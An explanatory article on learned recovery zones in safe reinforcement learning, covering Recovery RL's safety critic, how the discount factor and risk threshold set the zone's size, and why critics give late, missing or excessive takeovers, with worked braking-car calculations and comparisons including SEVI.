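# When a Learned Recovery Zone Is Wrong: Late Takeovers, Excessive Takeovers and Failed Recoveries in Safe Reinforcement Learning

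## How a learned recovery zone hands control to a recovery policy

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives a description of the current situation (the state), chooses an action, and receives a number (the reward) that measures progress on the task. Over many attempts, called episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward. Along the way, a robot can fall and break, or a robot arm can knock over a carton of milk, which someone has to clean up before training can continue. Safe reinforcement learning tries to keep such events rare, both during and after training.

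Some methods use two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward. The recovery policy takes control when danger is near and tries to return the agent (the robot, car or program that acts) to safer states. A learned function called the safety critic estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it, and the recovery zone is the set of situations where that estimate is too high. Because the critic learns from limited data, the zone can be too small, so the recovery policy takes over late, or too large, so the task policy rarely acts.

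The fully learned version of this arrangement goes back to *Recovery RL* (2020), by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, and most later work on learned recovery zones builds on or criticizes it.

### The critic, the zone and the switching rule

The designer must first specify what the agent should avoid. In Recovery RL this is a binary signal c, equal to 1 if the current state violates a constraint (a collision, a toppled block) and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues chose a binary signal because people find it easier to supply than a graded one. However, the signal stays at 0 until a violation has happened, so all advance warning has to come from the critic.

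The critic assigns a value Q to each pair of a state s and an action a, and this value obeys a recursion:

Q(s,a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ is the risk discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If the current state is already a violation, Q is 1 and the second term vanishes, since the episode is over. Otherwise, the current risk is the average risk one step later, multiplied by γ. A violation that will occur with probability p exactly k steps from now therefore adds p·γᵏ to Q. If γ is 1, Q is the probability that a violation ever happens. When γ is below 1, Q also depends on how soon the violation would happen, so a certain crash far ahead can have the same Q as an unlikely one close by.

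Nobody can calculate Q exactly for a real robot, so a neural network approximates it. For each recorded step, training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and the right-hand side of the recursion, using the network's own estimate for the next step. High risk estimates therefore spread backwards from recorded violations, step by step, to the states that led up to them. Thananjeyan and colleagues' implementation trains two copies of the critic together and uses the higher of their two estimates, which tends to make the result more cautious.

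The recovery zone is the set of all state-action pairs (s,a) with Q(s,a) above a risk threshold ε. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent executes it unless the pair falls in the zone, in which case the agent executes an action from the recovery policy instead. The rule depends only on the current state and proposed action, so control returns to the task policy as soon as one of its proposals scores ε or less.

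The recovery zone is a set of state-action pairs. Just above an obstacle, a move down can be inside the zone while a move up is outside it, and plots of the trained critic show higher scores for downward moves there. Thananjeyan and colleagues also discuss a simpler critic that scores only states. With that critic, the recovery policy could take over only after the agent had reached an unsafe state, whereas scoring pairs lets it take over before the agent takes the action that leads there.

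The critic's recursion takes the next action a′ from the composite policy, which is what the agent actually executes, including takeovers. Q is therefore the risk of taking one action and then continuing with the recovery policy available to take over. An action that leads towards danger can have a low Q because the recovery policy would bring the agent back to safety. This makes the definition circular, because the zone depends on how good the recovery policy is and when it takes over, which the zone itself determines.

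Control engineers use the more general term "safety filter" for such systems. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety filter as having a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides the proposed action when the check fails. In Recovery RL, the critic is the monitor, the recovery policy is the fallback, and the threshold rule is the intervention scheme. Wang and colleagues' filters keep the system safe if their mathematical certificate is valid, whereas Recovery RL relies on a learned critic's estimate, which may be wrong.

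Some systems do not use a learned zone. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), by Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, a fixed recovery controller takes over a walking robot whenever the robot's distance from a nominal upright pose exceeds a limit that the designer sets. Like a learned zone, this limit can be badly placed, but the designer knows where it is.

### One pass of the Recovery RL algorithm

Thananjeyan and colleagues took the critic from *Learning to be Safe* (2020), which used the risk estimate both to reject dangerous actions and in the training objective of a single policy. They argued that it is hard for one policy to pursue both aims, because exploring to learn the task often conflicts with avoiding violations. Earlier schemes with separate backup controllers mostly assumed that the designer knew roughly how the system moves or exactly where the constraints lie, whereas Recovery RL learns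 both from data.

Before the task policy acts, the algorithm starts by training the critic and the recovery policy offline on recorded steps that include violations. These recordings need to show how violations happen, but they don't need to show the task being done well. The researchers produced the violations deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where a gripper must lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to the controls once it was close. Violating states appeared in 1,163 of the 10,000 steps in the maze data and 363 of the 20,000 steps in the block-lifting data.

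Then the agent starts to act, and each time step runs as follows.

1. The task policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The critic scores that pair of state and action.
3. If the score is at most ε, the agent executes the proposal. If it is higher, the agent executes the recovery policy's action.
4. The algorithm records the next state, the reward and whether a violation occurred. It keeps one memory for the task policy (relabelled with the proposed action, even when the agent executed another) and a second one, which already holds the offline data, for the recovery policy and the critic.
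5. All three components train on their memories. After a violation the environment resets.

The recovery policy is designed only to choose actions with low Q. Thananjeyan and colleagues built it in two ways. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action that the critic scores lowest. The model-based version learns to predict how the system moves, simulates candidate sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest total risk. In both versions, the critic determines when the recovery policy acts and defines its objective.

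Most of the benefit seems to come from the offline stage. On the block-lifting task, performance fell sharply when the researchers removed pretraining, but much less when they kept it and froze the critic and the recovery policy afterwards. One thousand offline steps were enough for good results. The zone for that task was therefore largely learned before the task policy took its first action, and its shape depended heavily on which accidents the researchers had chosen to stage.

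Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's, and it was about 3 times better on a physical surgical robot steering around obstacles. Because the ratio combines success and safety, it can't be used to tell whether the zone was the right size. The mechanism is easier to see in the maze task, which Thananjeyan and colleagues describe on the project's web page. At first the task policy has no information about the walls, so it tries to go straight through them to the goal and the recovery policy keeps stopping it. Late in training, the task policy navigates the maze with few takeovers.

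The design is still in use. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies the same recursion and switching rule to a robot arm that learns to insert a USB plug. It also has the recovery policy take over when the critic has too little evidence for its estimate. Shithil and Liu acknowledge that a critic and a recovery policy learned from finite data cannot guarantee zero violations. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) keeps the two policies and the threshold but gets its risk estimate from a learned model that predicts the next few steps.

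### Three boundaries

Whether a zone is the right size depends on a comparison between three boundaries, which are easy to confuse.

The limit of recovery is the boundary between states where some policy could still avoid a violation and states where none could. Wang and colleagues call the region inside it the maximal safe set. A state outside it is a dead end, though it may not look like one because the violation may still be several seconds away. The limit depends only on the physics and the constraint, so training does not change it.

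The reach of the recovery policy is the region from which the trained policy avoids a violation. It can never extend past the limit of recovery, which includes every state from which any policy could avoid one. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and show that training can narrow the gap between the two. They trained a policy to stop a car before an obstacle and mapped the states from which it succeeded. The region was small after 10 training iterations, but after 10,000 it was nearly as large as any policy could achieve. The gap can also be a fixed feature of a policy. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) simulate a car whose policy steers towards the centre of the lane only when the car is already close to it, and steers away otherwise. That policy is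 safe only in a region around the centreline, although other policies could avoid a violation from some states outside that region.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) define a recoverable set relative to one given policy, which must bring the system to a known safe region within a fixed time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a similar definition. Below, a state is called recoverable if at least one policy could still avoid a violation from it, whether or not the trained recovery policy can.

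The edge of the zone is where the critic's estimate crosses ε, and it need not match either of the other boundaries. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) point out that the set of actions Recovery RL's critic allows may be smaller than the largest set that could be safe, which leads to needless takeovers. They mention only this kind of error, but a learned critic can also give a low risk score to an action that ends in a crash. Shithil and Liu warn that the critic's estimates may degrade where training data are sparse.

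Ideally, the recovery zone would contain exactly those task actions after which the recovery policy cannot bring the agent back. The zone is too small if it omits some of these actions, because the agent then executes them and the recovery policy takes over in a state it cannot handle. It is too large if it includes actions after which the recovery policy could still have brought the agent back. A designer may want the zone to be slightly too large as a margin against noise. If outcomes are random, "can bring the agent back" has to mean that the probability of a violation stays below some tolerance, which is how Goodall and Belardinelli define their safe sets.

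A recovery zone should be judged by where the trained recovery policy can recover, rather than where recovery is possible at all, because the trained policy is the one that will get control. If that policy performs poorly, even a zone that exactly follows the limit of recovery is too small. The same zone can also be too small in one part of the state space and too large in another. Training changes both the critic and the recovery policy, so a zone that fits today may not fit after another thousand episodes.

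### The braking car

A car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed. The task policy, which earns reward for progress, holds the speed. The recovery policy brakes. Hitting the wall violates the constraint.

The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s every second, so a full stop from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds. The car's average speed while braking is 10 m/s, so it covers 40 m. In general, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, here 20²/(2·5) = 40 m. Yang and colleagues use the same formula, with stronger brakes, to draw the maximum safe region in their braking example.

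For this car, the limit of recovery is therefore 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and 10 m at 10 m/s, because halving the speed quarters the stopping distance. A car doing 20 m/s at 30 m from the wall has not crashed yet, but it is in a dead end because it can no longer stop in time.

The distance the recovery policy needs to stop the car depends on how hard it has learned to brake. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m, so it will hit the wall if it takes over between 40 and 50 m away, even though braking at the full 5 m/s² would stop the car in time. Unless stated otherwise, the recovery policy in this example brakes at 5 m/s² and can therefore stop the car from as close as 40 m, the limit of recovery.

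The edge of the zone is the distance at which the critic's score for holding the speed one step longer first exceeds ε. Its position depends on the crashes in the training data, the recovery policy, and the values of γ and ε. The critic does not contain the formula for the stopping distance.

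## How the discount factor and the risk threshold set the size of the zone

In a system like Recovery RL, the designer sets the edge of the recovery zone only indirectly, by choosing the risk discount factor γ and the risk threshold ε. If these values do not suit the task, the recovery policy takes over at the wrong time even when the critic makes no errors.

### Warning time

Suppose a violation is certain to happen k steps from now. An exact critic returns γᵏ, so the recovery policy takes over once γᵏ is greater than ε. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln γ is negative, gives

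k < ln ε / ln γ

The right-hand side is the warning time. In Recovery RL's Navigation 1 task, a point has to reach a goal on a plane without hitting obstacles. There, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, so the warning time is ln 0.3 / ln 0.8, or about 5.4 steps. Because steps are whole numbers, the recovery policy takes over 5 steps before the violation, when the score is 0.33. One step earlier, the score is 0.26 and the agent still executes the task policy's action.

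Thananjeyan and colleagues list γ and ε for each of their tasks but give no warning times, so the ones below are calculated from those values. The last column is for a violation that has only a 40% chance of happening.

| Task | γ | ε | Warning time, certain violation (steps) | Warning time, 40% chance (steps) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
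| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Block lifting, model-based recovery | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Block lifting with a moving obstacle, model-based recovery | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Physical robot, image input | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and ε to get the best ratio of successes to violations. The warning times resulted from that tuning, not from measuring how long the recovery policy needs.

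Whether five steps are enough depends on how long a step lasts. The car in this example drives at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. Its critic learned from recordings in which the car held its speed until it hit the wall, so it scores the crash as certain. If the car acts every half second, it covers 10 m per step. With the Navigation 1 settings, the recovery policy takes over 50 m from the wall and stops the car in time. With the Maze settings, it takes over at 20 m and the car crashes. If the car instead acts every tenth of a second, five steps cover only 10 m, and the Navigation 1 settings fail too. To keep the same warning time, the designer would have to raise γ from 0.8 to about 0.956, the fifth root of 0.8.

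Shithil and Liu use a much higher γ of 0.99 in SEVI. Their thresholds for three tasks are 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65, which by the same formula give warning times of about 82, 49 and 43 steps. The robot that inserts a USB plug acts 10 times a second, so its 43-step warning lasts 4.3 seconds, about a third of an episode. The simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack acts 50 times a second, so its 82-step warning lasts only 1.6 seconds. Shithil and Liu chose the thresholds by testing candidate values on 50 successful and 50 failed runs and keeping those that best separated safe actions from unsafe ones.

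### Uncertain violations

If the violation has probability p, the exact score is p·γᵏ and the condition for takeover becomes k < ln(ε/p) / ln γ. In Navigation 1, a violation with probability 0.4 triggers takeover only when 0.4·0.8ᵏ is above 0.3, which means k must be below about 1.3. If p is no higher than ε, takeover never happens, so with ε at 0.3 the agent will execute an action with a 29% chance of causing a crash on the next step.

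When a violation has probability p instead of being certain, the warning time is ln p / ln γ steps shorter, whatever the threshold. For p = 0.4, that is 4.1 steps at γ = 0.8 and 1.5 steps at γ = 0.55. The settings for Navigation 1 and the physical robot give nearly the same warning time for a certain violation, but the physical robot's lower γ gives it almost three times as much warning when the probability is 40%. In SEVI, all three thresholds are above 0.4, so a 40% risk never triggers a takeover through the risk score alone, although SEVI's separate check for missing evidence might trigger one.

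Errors in the critic have the same effect. A critic that returns 80% of the correct score shortens the warning by ln 0.8 / ln γ steps. This is exactly one step at γ = 0.8 and 22 steps at γ = 0.99, which is about half the warning time in the USB task.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter inside a learned model of the environment. Their safety value converts directly into a discounted risk score q between 0 and 1. They prove a related bound: the expected number of steps until failure is at least ln q / ln γ. This average can be long even when failure may be imminent. For example, at γ = 0.8, a 40% chance of failing on the next step scores 0.32, about the same as a certain failure five steps away. The bound for a score of 0.32 is 5.1 steps.

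### Why a high discount factor spreads risk

A higher γ gives earlier warning, but γ can be set too close to 1. Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted the pretrained critic for their navigation tasks at several values of γ. As γ rose, the score climbed more gradually towards the obstacles, which allows earlier detection. At the highest value, high scores had spread through so much of the space that it was difficult to distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

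Under the recursion, each step back from a violation multiplies the score by γ. Ten steps before a certain violation, the score is 0.001 at γ = 0.5, 0.11 at γ = 0.8 and 0.90 at γ = 0.99. When γ is close to 1, neighbouring states have similar scores, because the difference between a violation k steps away and one k + 1 steps away is (1 − γ)·γᵏ. Five steps from a violation, that difference is 0.066 at γ = 0.8 and less than 0.01 at γ = 0.99, where a small error in the network can move the edge of the zone by several steps.

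A high γ also gives more weight to violations much further ahead. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) interprets discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the episode ends at random after each step. The discounted safety value is then exactly the probability that no violation happens before this random end, and Recovery RL's Q is one minus that. Eisele and colleagues call the average length of such an episode, 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. It is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. In a cluttered space, a policy that is still exploring clumsily may hit something within 100 steps from almost anywhere, so even an exact critic of that policy would give high scores almost everywhere.

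Raising γ without changing ε therefore enlarges the zone. In the Maze task, raising γ from 0.5 to 0.8 at the same threshold would lengthen the warning time from 2.7 to 8.5 steps. In the three navigation tasks in the table, Thananjeyan and colleagues paired each higher γ with a higher ε, which offsets part of this effect.

Setting γ to 1 would make Q a plain probability, but the recursion might then have more than one solution. For example, if a car is parked forever in a safe place, its current state is not a violation and its next state is the same as its current one. At γ = 1 the recursion therefore reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. At γ = 0.99 it reduces to Q = 0.99·Q, and the only solution is 0. Li and colleagues introduce discounting because their undiscounted recursion is generally not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not shrink the error. With discounting,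 each update shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size.

Training and defining the zone can also use separate risk measures. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) suggests learning with a discounted risk and comparing a second, undiscounted estimate with the risk limit. In RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli train the recovery policy with a cost that is the same whenever the violation occurs, and define the zone by the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps. A violation therefore counts equally at any step within that horizon and not at all beyond it.

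### A threshold that keeps the agent out of dead ends

Is there a value of ε that puts the edge of the zone in the right place? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, prove that there is one under strong assumptions. Their method is a variant of Recovery RL in which the critic scores the recovery policy instead of the composite policy. They assume that every dead end leads to a violation within H steps, whatever the agent does, and that each action has one predictable outcome. The threshold is then

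ε = γᴴ

The proof is short.

1. From a dead end, no policy can delay the violation beyond H steps. By Zhang and colleagues' way of counting, the score of a dead end is therefore at least γᴴ⁻¹.
2. An action that leads into a dead end comes one step earlier, so its score is at least γ·γᴴ⁻¹ = γᴴ.
3. The agent executes a task action only if its score is strictly below ε. With ε = γᴴ, every action that leads into a dead end fails this test.
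4. An agent that starts in a recoverable state therefore never enters a dead end through an action of the task policy.

The recovery policy's own actions do not go through the test, so the result also depends on that policy avoiding dead ends by itself. The best possible recovery policy does so, and its exact critic gives every recoverable state a score of 0. Under these assumptions, the zone contains exactly the actions that lead into dead ends. A smaller positive threshold would work equally well, because no action scores between 0 and γᴴ.

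### Where the theorem breaks down

The designer has to know H. With γ = 0.8 and an assumed H of 5, ε is 0.8⁵, or 0.328. If a dead end takes 10 steps to produce a violation, the action that leads into it can score as little as 0.8¹⁰, or 0.107, which is below ε, so the agent executes it. The score rises as the violation approaches, but it does not reach ε until about five steps before the violation, when no policy can prevent it.

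H is easy to underestimate because it has to cover the slowest route to a violation. A car that has just passed the 40 m limit hits the wall after 2 seconds if it holds its speed, but after almost 4 seconds if it brakes as hard as it can. With half-second steps, H is therefore 8 rather than 4, and ε should be 0.17 rather than 0.41. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a long time to failure means some controllers can delay a failure they cannot prevent. Goodall and Belardinelli give the extreme example of a submarine that fails to resurface, where the crew may still have plenty of oxygen when the return trip has already become impossible.

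A designer could choose a very large H to be safe, but then γ must also be large. If the car acts every tenth of a second, H is 40. With γ = 0.8, the threshold would be about 0.0001, far too small for a neural network to resolve reliably. With γ = 0.99, it would be 0.67, which a network can resolve, but the scores would then spread as described above.

Noise is a more serious problem, because the theorem's guarantee fails under noise even when H is correct. With γ at 0.8 and H at 5, an action that has a 50% chance of leading into a dead end and is otherwise harmless can score as low as 0.164, half of 0.328, which is low enough to pass the test.

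Real robots and some of the simulations are noisy. Navigation 1 adds Gaussian noise to every movement. The physical surgical robot is driven by cables and moves relatively imprecisely. Its critic also works from small camera images and a limited set of recorded steps, so its scores contain errors that the theorem assumes are absent. Its recovery policy is not guaranteed to be optimal either. Eisele and colleagues point out that with unbounded noise they can make claims about safety only over a finite horizon. If any step can bring a sufficiently large disturbance, no state is safe forever and a maximum time to failure may not exist.

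Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes are random and the critic's knowledge is incomplete, so in practice they use a small ε. What counts as small depends on γ. One of their comparisons uses ε = 0.7, which for H = 10 would satisfy the theorem only if γ were at least 0.965.

In a noisy environment, actions that a designer would allow also score above 0, so lowering the threshold begins to block them. The theorem leaves out this drawback. Discounting can also rank actions in the wrong order. At γ = 0.8, a 2% chance of a crash on the next step scores 0.016, while a 10% chance of entering a dead end that takes 10 steps to fail scores 0.011. Any threshold that blocks the second action also blocks the first, although the first is one-fifth as likely to end in a violation.

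Goodall and Belardinelli's fixed horizon removes this distortion if it is long enough. They assume a probabilistic version of the bound H, in which an action whose total risk reaches the threshold must also reach it within the horizon. They suggest lengthening the horizon until the agent is as safe as required, since lengthening it further only adds computation. Their threshold also has to be much stricter than the risk allowed for a whole episode. They compare it with an action's risk assuming that the recovery policy acts from the next step on, so every task action that passes the test adds some risk of its own, and the thresholds for all steps must add up to no more than the risk allowed for the episode. If that total is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step. Goodall and Belardinelli consider an equal split typically too conservative, so they track how much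 of the allowed risk remains and subtract only the risk of an immediate violation at each step, which avoids counting the same future risk twice.

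## Zones that are too small: takeover after recovery has become impossible

Suppose the critic's score for the car first exceeds ε when the wall is 30 m away. The recovery policy brakes at once, at the full 5 m/s², but the car needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Its speed v when it reaches the wall follows from the braking formula:

v² = 20² − 2·5·30 = 100, so v = 10 m/s

The car hits the wall at 36 km/h, two seconds after the takeover. Even if the recovery policy takes over at 38 m, just one 0.1-second step too late, the car hits the wall at about 16 km/h.

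Braking from 30 m removes three quarters of the car's kinetic energy before the impact, but Recovery RL's binary signal is the same for a crash at 10 m/s as for one at 20 m/s. Once the car is in a dead end, the recovery policy's only remaining incentive to brake is that a later crash has a lower discounted score.

### Late alarms and missing alarms

An alarm is late if the score exceeds ε only after the recovery policy can no longer prevent the violation. It is missing if the score never exceeds ε before the violation. The same error can cause either, depending on its size. For the car with half-second steps and the Navigation 1 settings (γ = 0.8, ε = 0.3), the recovery policy has to take over at least four steps before the crash, when the correct score is 0.41. If the critic returns less than about 73% of the correct score, the alarm is late. One step before the crash the correct score is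 0.8, so a critic that returns less than about 37% of it never gives an alarm.

In a simulated task from *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. An existing learned safety filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to be saved. In Recovery RL's experiments on a physical robot, the main problem seems to have been that no alarm was raised at all, since most collisions happened while the task policy was still in control.

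A designer can often fix a late alarm by raising γ or lowering ε, because the score rises and only has to cross the threshold sooner. A missing alarm is much harder to fix. If the critic gives the last action before a crash the same low score as thousands of harmless actions, any threshold that blocks that action also blocks the harmless ones.

### How critics come to underestimate risk

One cause is that violations are rare in the training data. In Recovery RL's block-lifting data, 363 of 20,000 steps (1.8%) were violations, and only those steps push the critic's scores up. On all the others, the recursion just requires the score to equal γ times the next score, so a critic that returned 0 everywhere would fit them perfectly.

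However, the share of violations in the data does not reliably predict how well a critic will do. The physical robot's data contained 649 violations in 6,000 steps, about 11%, and its critic still missed most collisions. In block lifting, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a block toppled. The quality of the sensor data and how closely the staged accidents resemble those the agent later has probably matter more than the number of violations.

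The critic also scores states unlike anything in its training data, and those scores can be far too low. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the filter learns from a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot will observe next. In situations outside the training data, the world model predicted that the robot would go straight from the edge of failure to a safe state. A critic trained on such predictions gives low risk scores to actions that lead to failure.

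Another cause is the search for low-risk actions. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's error on each is independently +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The average estimate for each action is correct, but the lower of the two estimates is 0.2 three times out of four and 0.4 otherwise, which averages 0.25. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.2. The action with the lowest estimated risk therefore tends to be one whose risk the critic has underestimated. The recursion then passes the error back to earlier states.

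In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in two widely used methods that train a single policy under a safety constraint. In several environments, the critics' cost estimates were consistently lower than the average cost over 1,000 episodes. To correct this, their method stores recent unsafe states and raises the estimated cost of similar states. It reduces this increase when the critic starts to overestimate. In their experiments, the method reduced violations without much loss of reward.

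*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports severe underestimation in a third single-policy method and replaces the estimate with a cautious upper bound from several critics. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) does the same and explains why the error matters more for safety than for reward. A reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a safety critic's score is compared with a fixed limit, so its absolute value has to be right. However, the upper bound also rules out some safe behaviour.

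Recovery RL has the same weakness in principle, because its recovery policy also seeks the action with the lowest score. Using the higher of two critics' estimates biases the score upward instead.

### Danger that the sensors do not show

Sometimes the critic never receives the information that distinguishes a safe state from an unsafe one. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested this with a robot arm and two cooking tasks.

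In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. A safety filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. A filter that also used an infrared camera succeeded every time. The researchers call this problem an estimation gap, because the ordinary camera's images do not show whether the wax is already above the limit.

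In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill once it happens, but not whether one is about to happen. The researchers call this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so for only one sequence.

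Overall accuracy can hide such a gap. In the wax task, a simple classifier using camera images labelled 87% of moments correctly as safe or overheated. Most moments were safe, though, and when the researchers gave both classes equal weight, accuracy fell to 63%. They estimated that the camera images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about the label, compared with 80% for the infrared images.

Lowering the threshold does not solve this problem. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same internal representation, and the filter then has to make the same decision in both. If the critic does not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one, the zone is either too small for the full bottle or too large for the empty one.

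### Failure signals that change too abruptly

A neural network fits gradual changes more easily than sudden jumps, and a failure signal is usually a jump. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem with a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 m/s among obstacles. An agile policy runs the robot to the goal, and a recovery policy takes over when a learned value is too high. The value estimates whether the agile policy, left alone, would reach the goal without a collision.

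The original failure signal was 1 during a collision and −1 at all other times. The theory behind the value function requires a signal that changes gradually, so He and colleagues relabelled the last ten steps before each collision in the simulated runs as −0.8, −0.6 and so on up to 1. They then trained one value network on the softened signal and one on the original.

Plots of both networks' values around three fixed obstacles, at several running speeds, show that the network without softening failed to mark collisions at the sides of the obstacles. It also marked patches directly in front of them as safer than the surrounding area. These patches are a second hazard because the recovery policy uses the same values to choose a safe direction. The comparison covers one set of obstacles and gives no collision rates, so it shows the fault but not how many crashes the fault would cause.

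Recovery RL's signal is just as abrupt, but discounting at γ = 0.8 already turns the jump into a slope. He et al. set γ to 0.999999, so discounting provides almost no slope. They also set the takeover threshold at −0.05, slightly below the theoretical boundary of 0, to allow for learning errors.

### SEVI: taking over when the critic lacks evidence

A critic's low scores are least reliable where the critic has little data, so Shithil and Liu gave SEVI a separate check for missing evidence.

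An ordinary critic returns one number for each state and action, whereas SEVI's critic returns four. The first, m, is the estimated risk on a logarithmic scale, which a standard formula converts to a probability. The second, ν, acts like a count of the observations that support m. The last two, α and β, describe how noisy those observations are, with an expected variance of β/(α − 1). The uncertainty is

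u = β / (ν · (α − 1))

The uncertainty u is the expected noise divided by the amount of evidence, ν, so it falls as evidence grows, just as the average of many measurements is more certain than a single one. With a noise variance of 0.9, for example, u is 0.9 if ν is 1 and 0.09 if ν is 10. The threshold for u in the USB task is 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over in the first case even if the estimated risk were low.

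The network learns all four numbers from the same recorded steps as an ordinary critic. A penalty in the training objective grows with both the size of the error and the amount of evidence the network assigns to its prediction, so it is largest for large errors made with high confidence. To check whether u reflects missing data, Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 recordings of the robot getting stuck between two ports, then tested them on 50 new recordings of the same failure. Critics trained on more recordings had lower uncertainty.

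The usual alternative is to train several critics and measure how much they disagree, but this takes longer to compute. On the real robot, an ensemble of five critics took 8.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.6 for SEVI and 2.4 for a single ordinary critic.

The recovery policy takes over when either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold. It learned offline from 150 to 200 recordings per task of a person steering the robot away from near-failures. Every critic in the comparison used the same trained recovery policy, so any difference in unsafe events should come from when the policy took over, not from how well it recovered.

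Shithil and Liu tested SEVI on two simulated tasks, block-stack (Block Plucking) and Transport Nut, and on USB insertion with the real robot. In Transport Nut, an arm carries a square nut to a peg, and dropping or jamming the nut counts as unsafe. The baseline is a point-estimate critic, which returns only a risk score. The changed conditions include new camera angles and object positions in simulation, and unfamiliar objects and cable layouts on the real robot.

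| | Block Plucking | Transport Nut | USB insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe trajectories caught, point-estimate critic | 77% | 23% | 58% |
| Unsafe trajectories caught, SEVI | 92% | 66% | 82% |
| Same, changed conditions, point-estimate critic | 61% | 38% | 51% |
| Same, changed conditions, SEVI | 73% | 48% | 57% |
| Unsafe events in training, point-estimate critic | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| Unsafe events in training, SEVI without the uncertainty rule | 234 | 360 | 32 |
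| Unsafe events in training, SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 |

On Transport Nut, SEVI caught more unsafe trajectories than the point-estimate critic while wrongly flagging slightly fewer safe ones (17% versus 19%).

Nearly all the benefit came from the uncertainty rule. Without it, SEVI's critic detected only 27% of unsafe trajectories on Transport Nut, and SEVI had about as many unsafe events in training as the baseline on all three tasks. This suggests that many of the baseline's failures happened in states where the critic had little data but still returned a low score.

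SEVI's alarms also came earlier. Shithil and Liu report that in Block Plucking the first alarm came at 0.29 of the maximum episode length for SEVI and 0.37 for the point-estimate critic, a difference of about half a second. In the USB task it was about a quarter of a second. These times are measured from the start of the episode, so they do not show how many alarms came early enough for the recovery policy to succeed. A trajectory can count as caught even if the robot was already in a dead end when the alarm came.

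The hardware evidence is thin, with only three three-hour training sessions per method on one task. The difference in unsafe events (15 ± 4 with SEVI against 35 ± 3) is large compared with the variation between sessions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but one task on one robot arm is weak evidence about other machines. Many failures also remained with SEVI, which still averaged one unsafe event every 12 minutes. On Transport Nut, where failures can happen while grasping, carrying or inserting the nut, unsafe events fell by only 13%. Under changed conditions, SEVI missed about half of the unsafe trajectories on that task and 43% on the USB task, although an uncertainty estimate should help most in unfamiliar conditions.

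### Errors that uncertainty does not reveal

A critic can be wrong in a situation that looks familiar. Cao and Bansal simulated a car whose world model had learned from 1,500 drives on normal ground, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. One of the filters they tested takes over when the predictions of an ensemble's models differ. The predictions stayed similar until the car crashed, because all the models had learned how the car moves on normal ground.

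A second filter, which raises its threshold when the critic's scores do not fit the critic's own recursion, also failed. For several steps after the car reached the patch, the critic's scores implied that the car was getting safer. A critic's scores can satisfy its recursion and still be wrong about how safe a state is, as with the critic that returns 0 everywhere.

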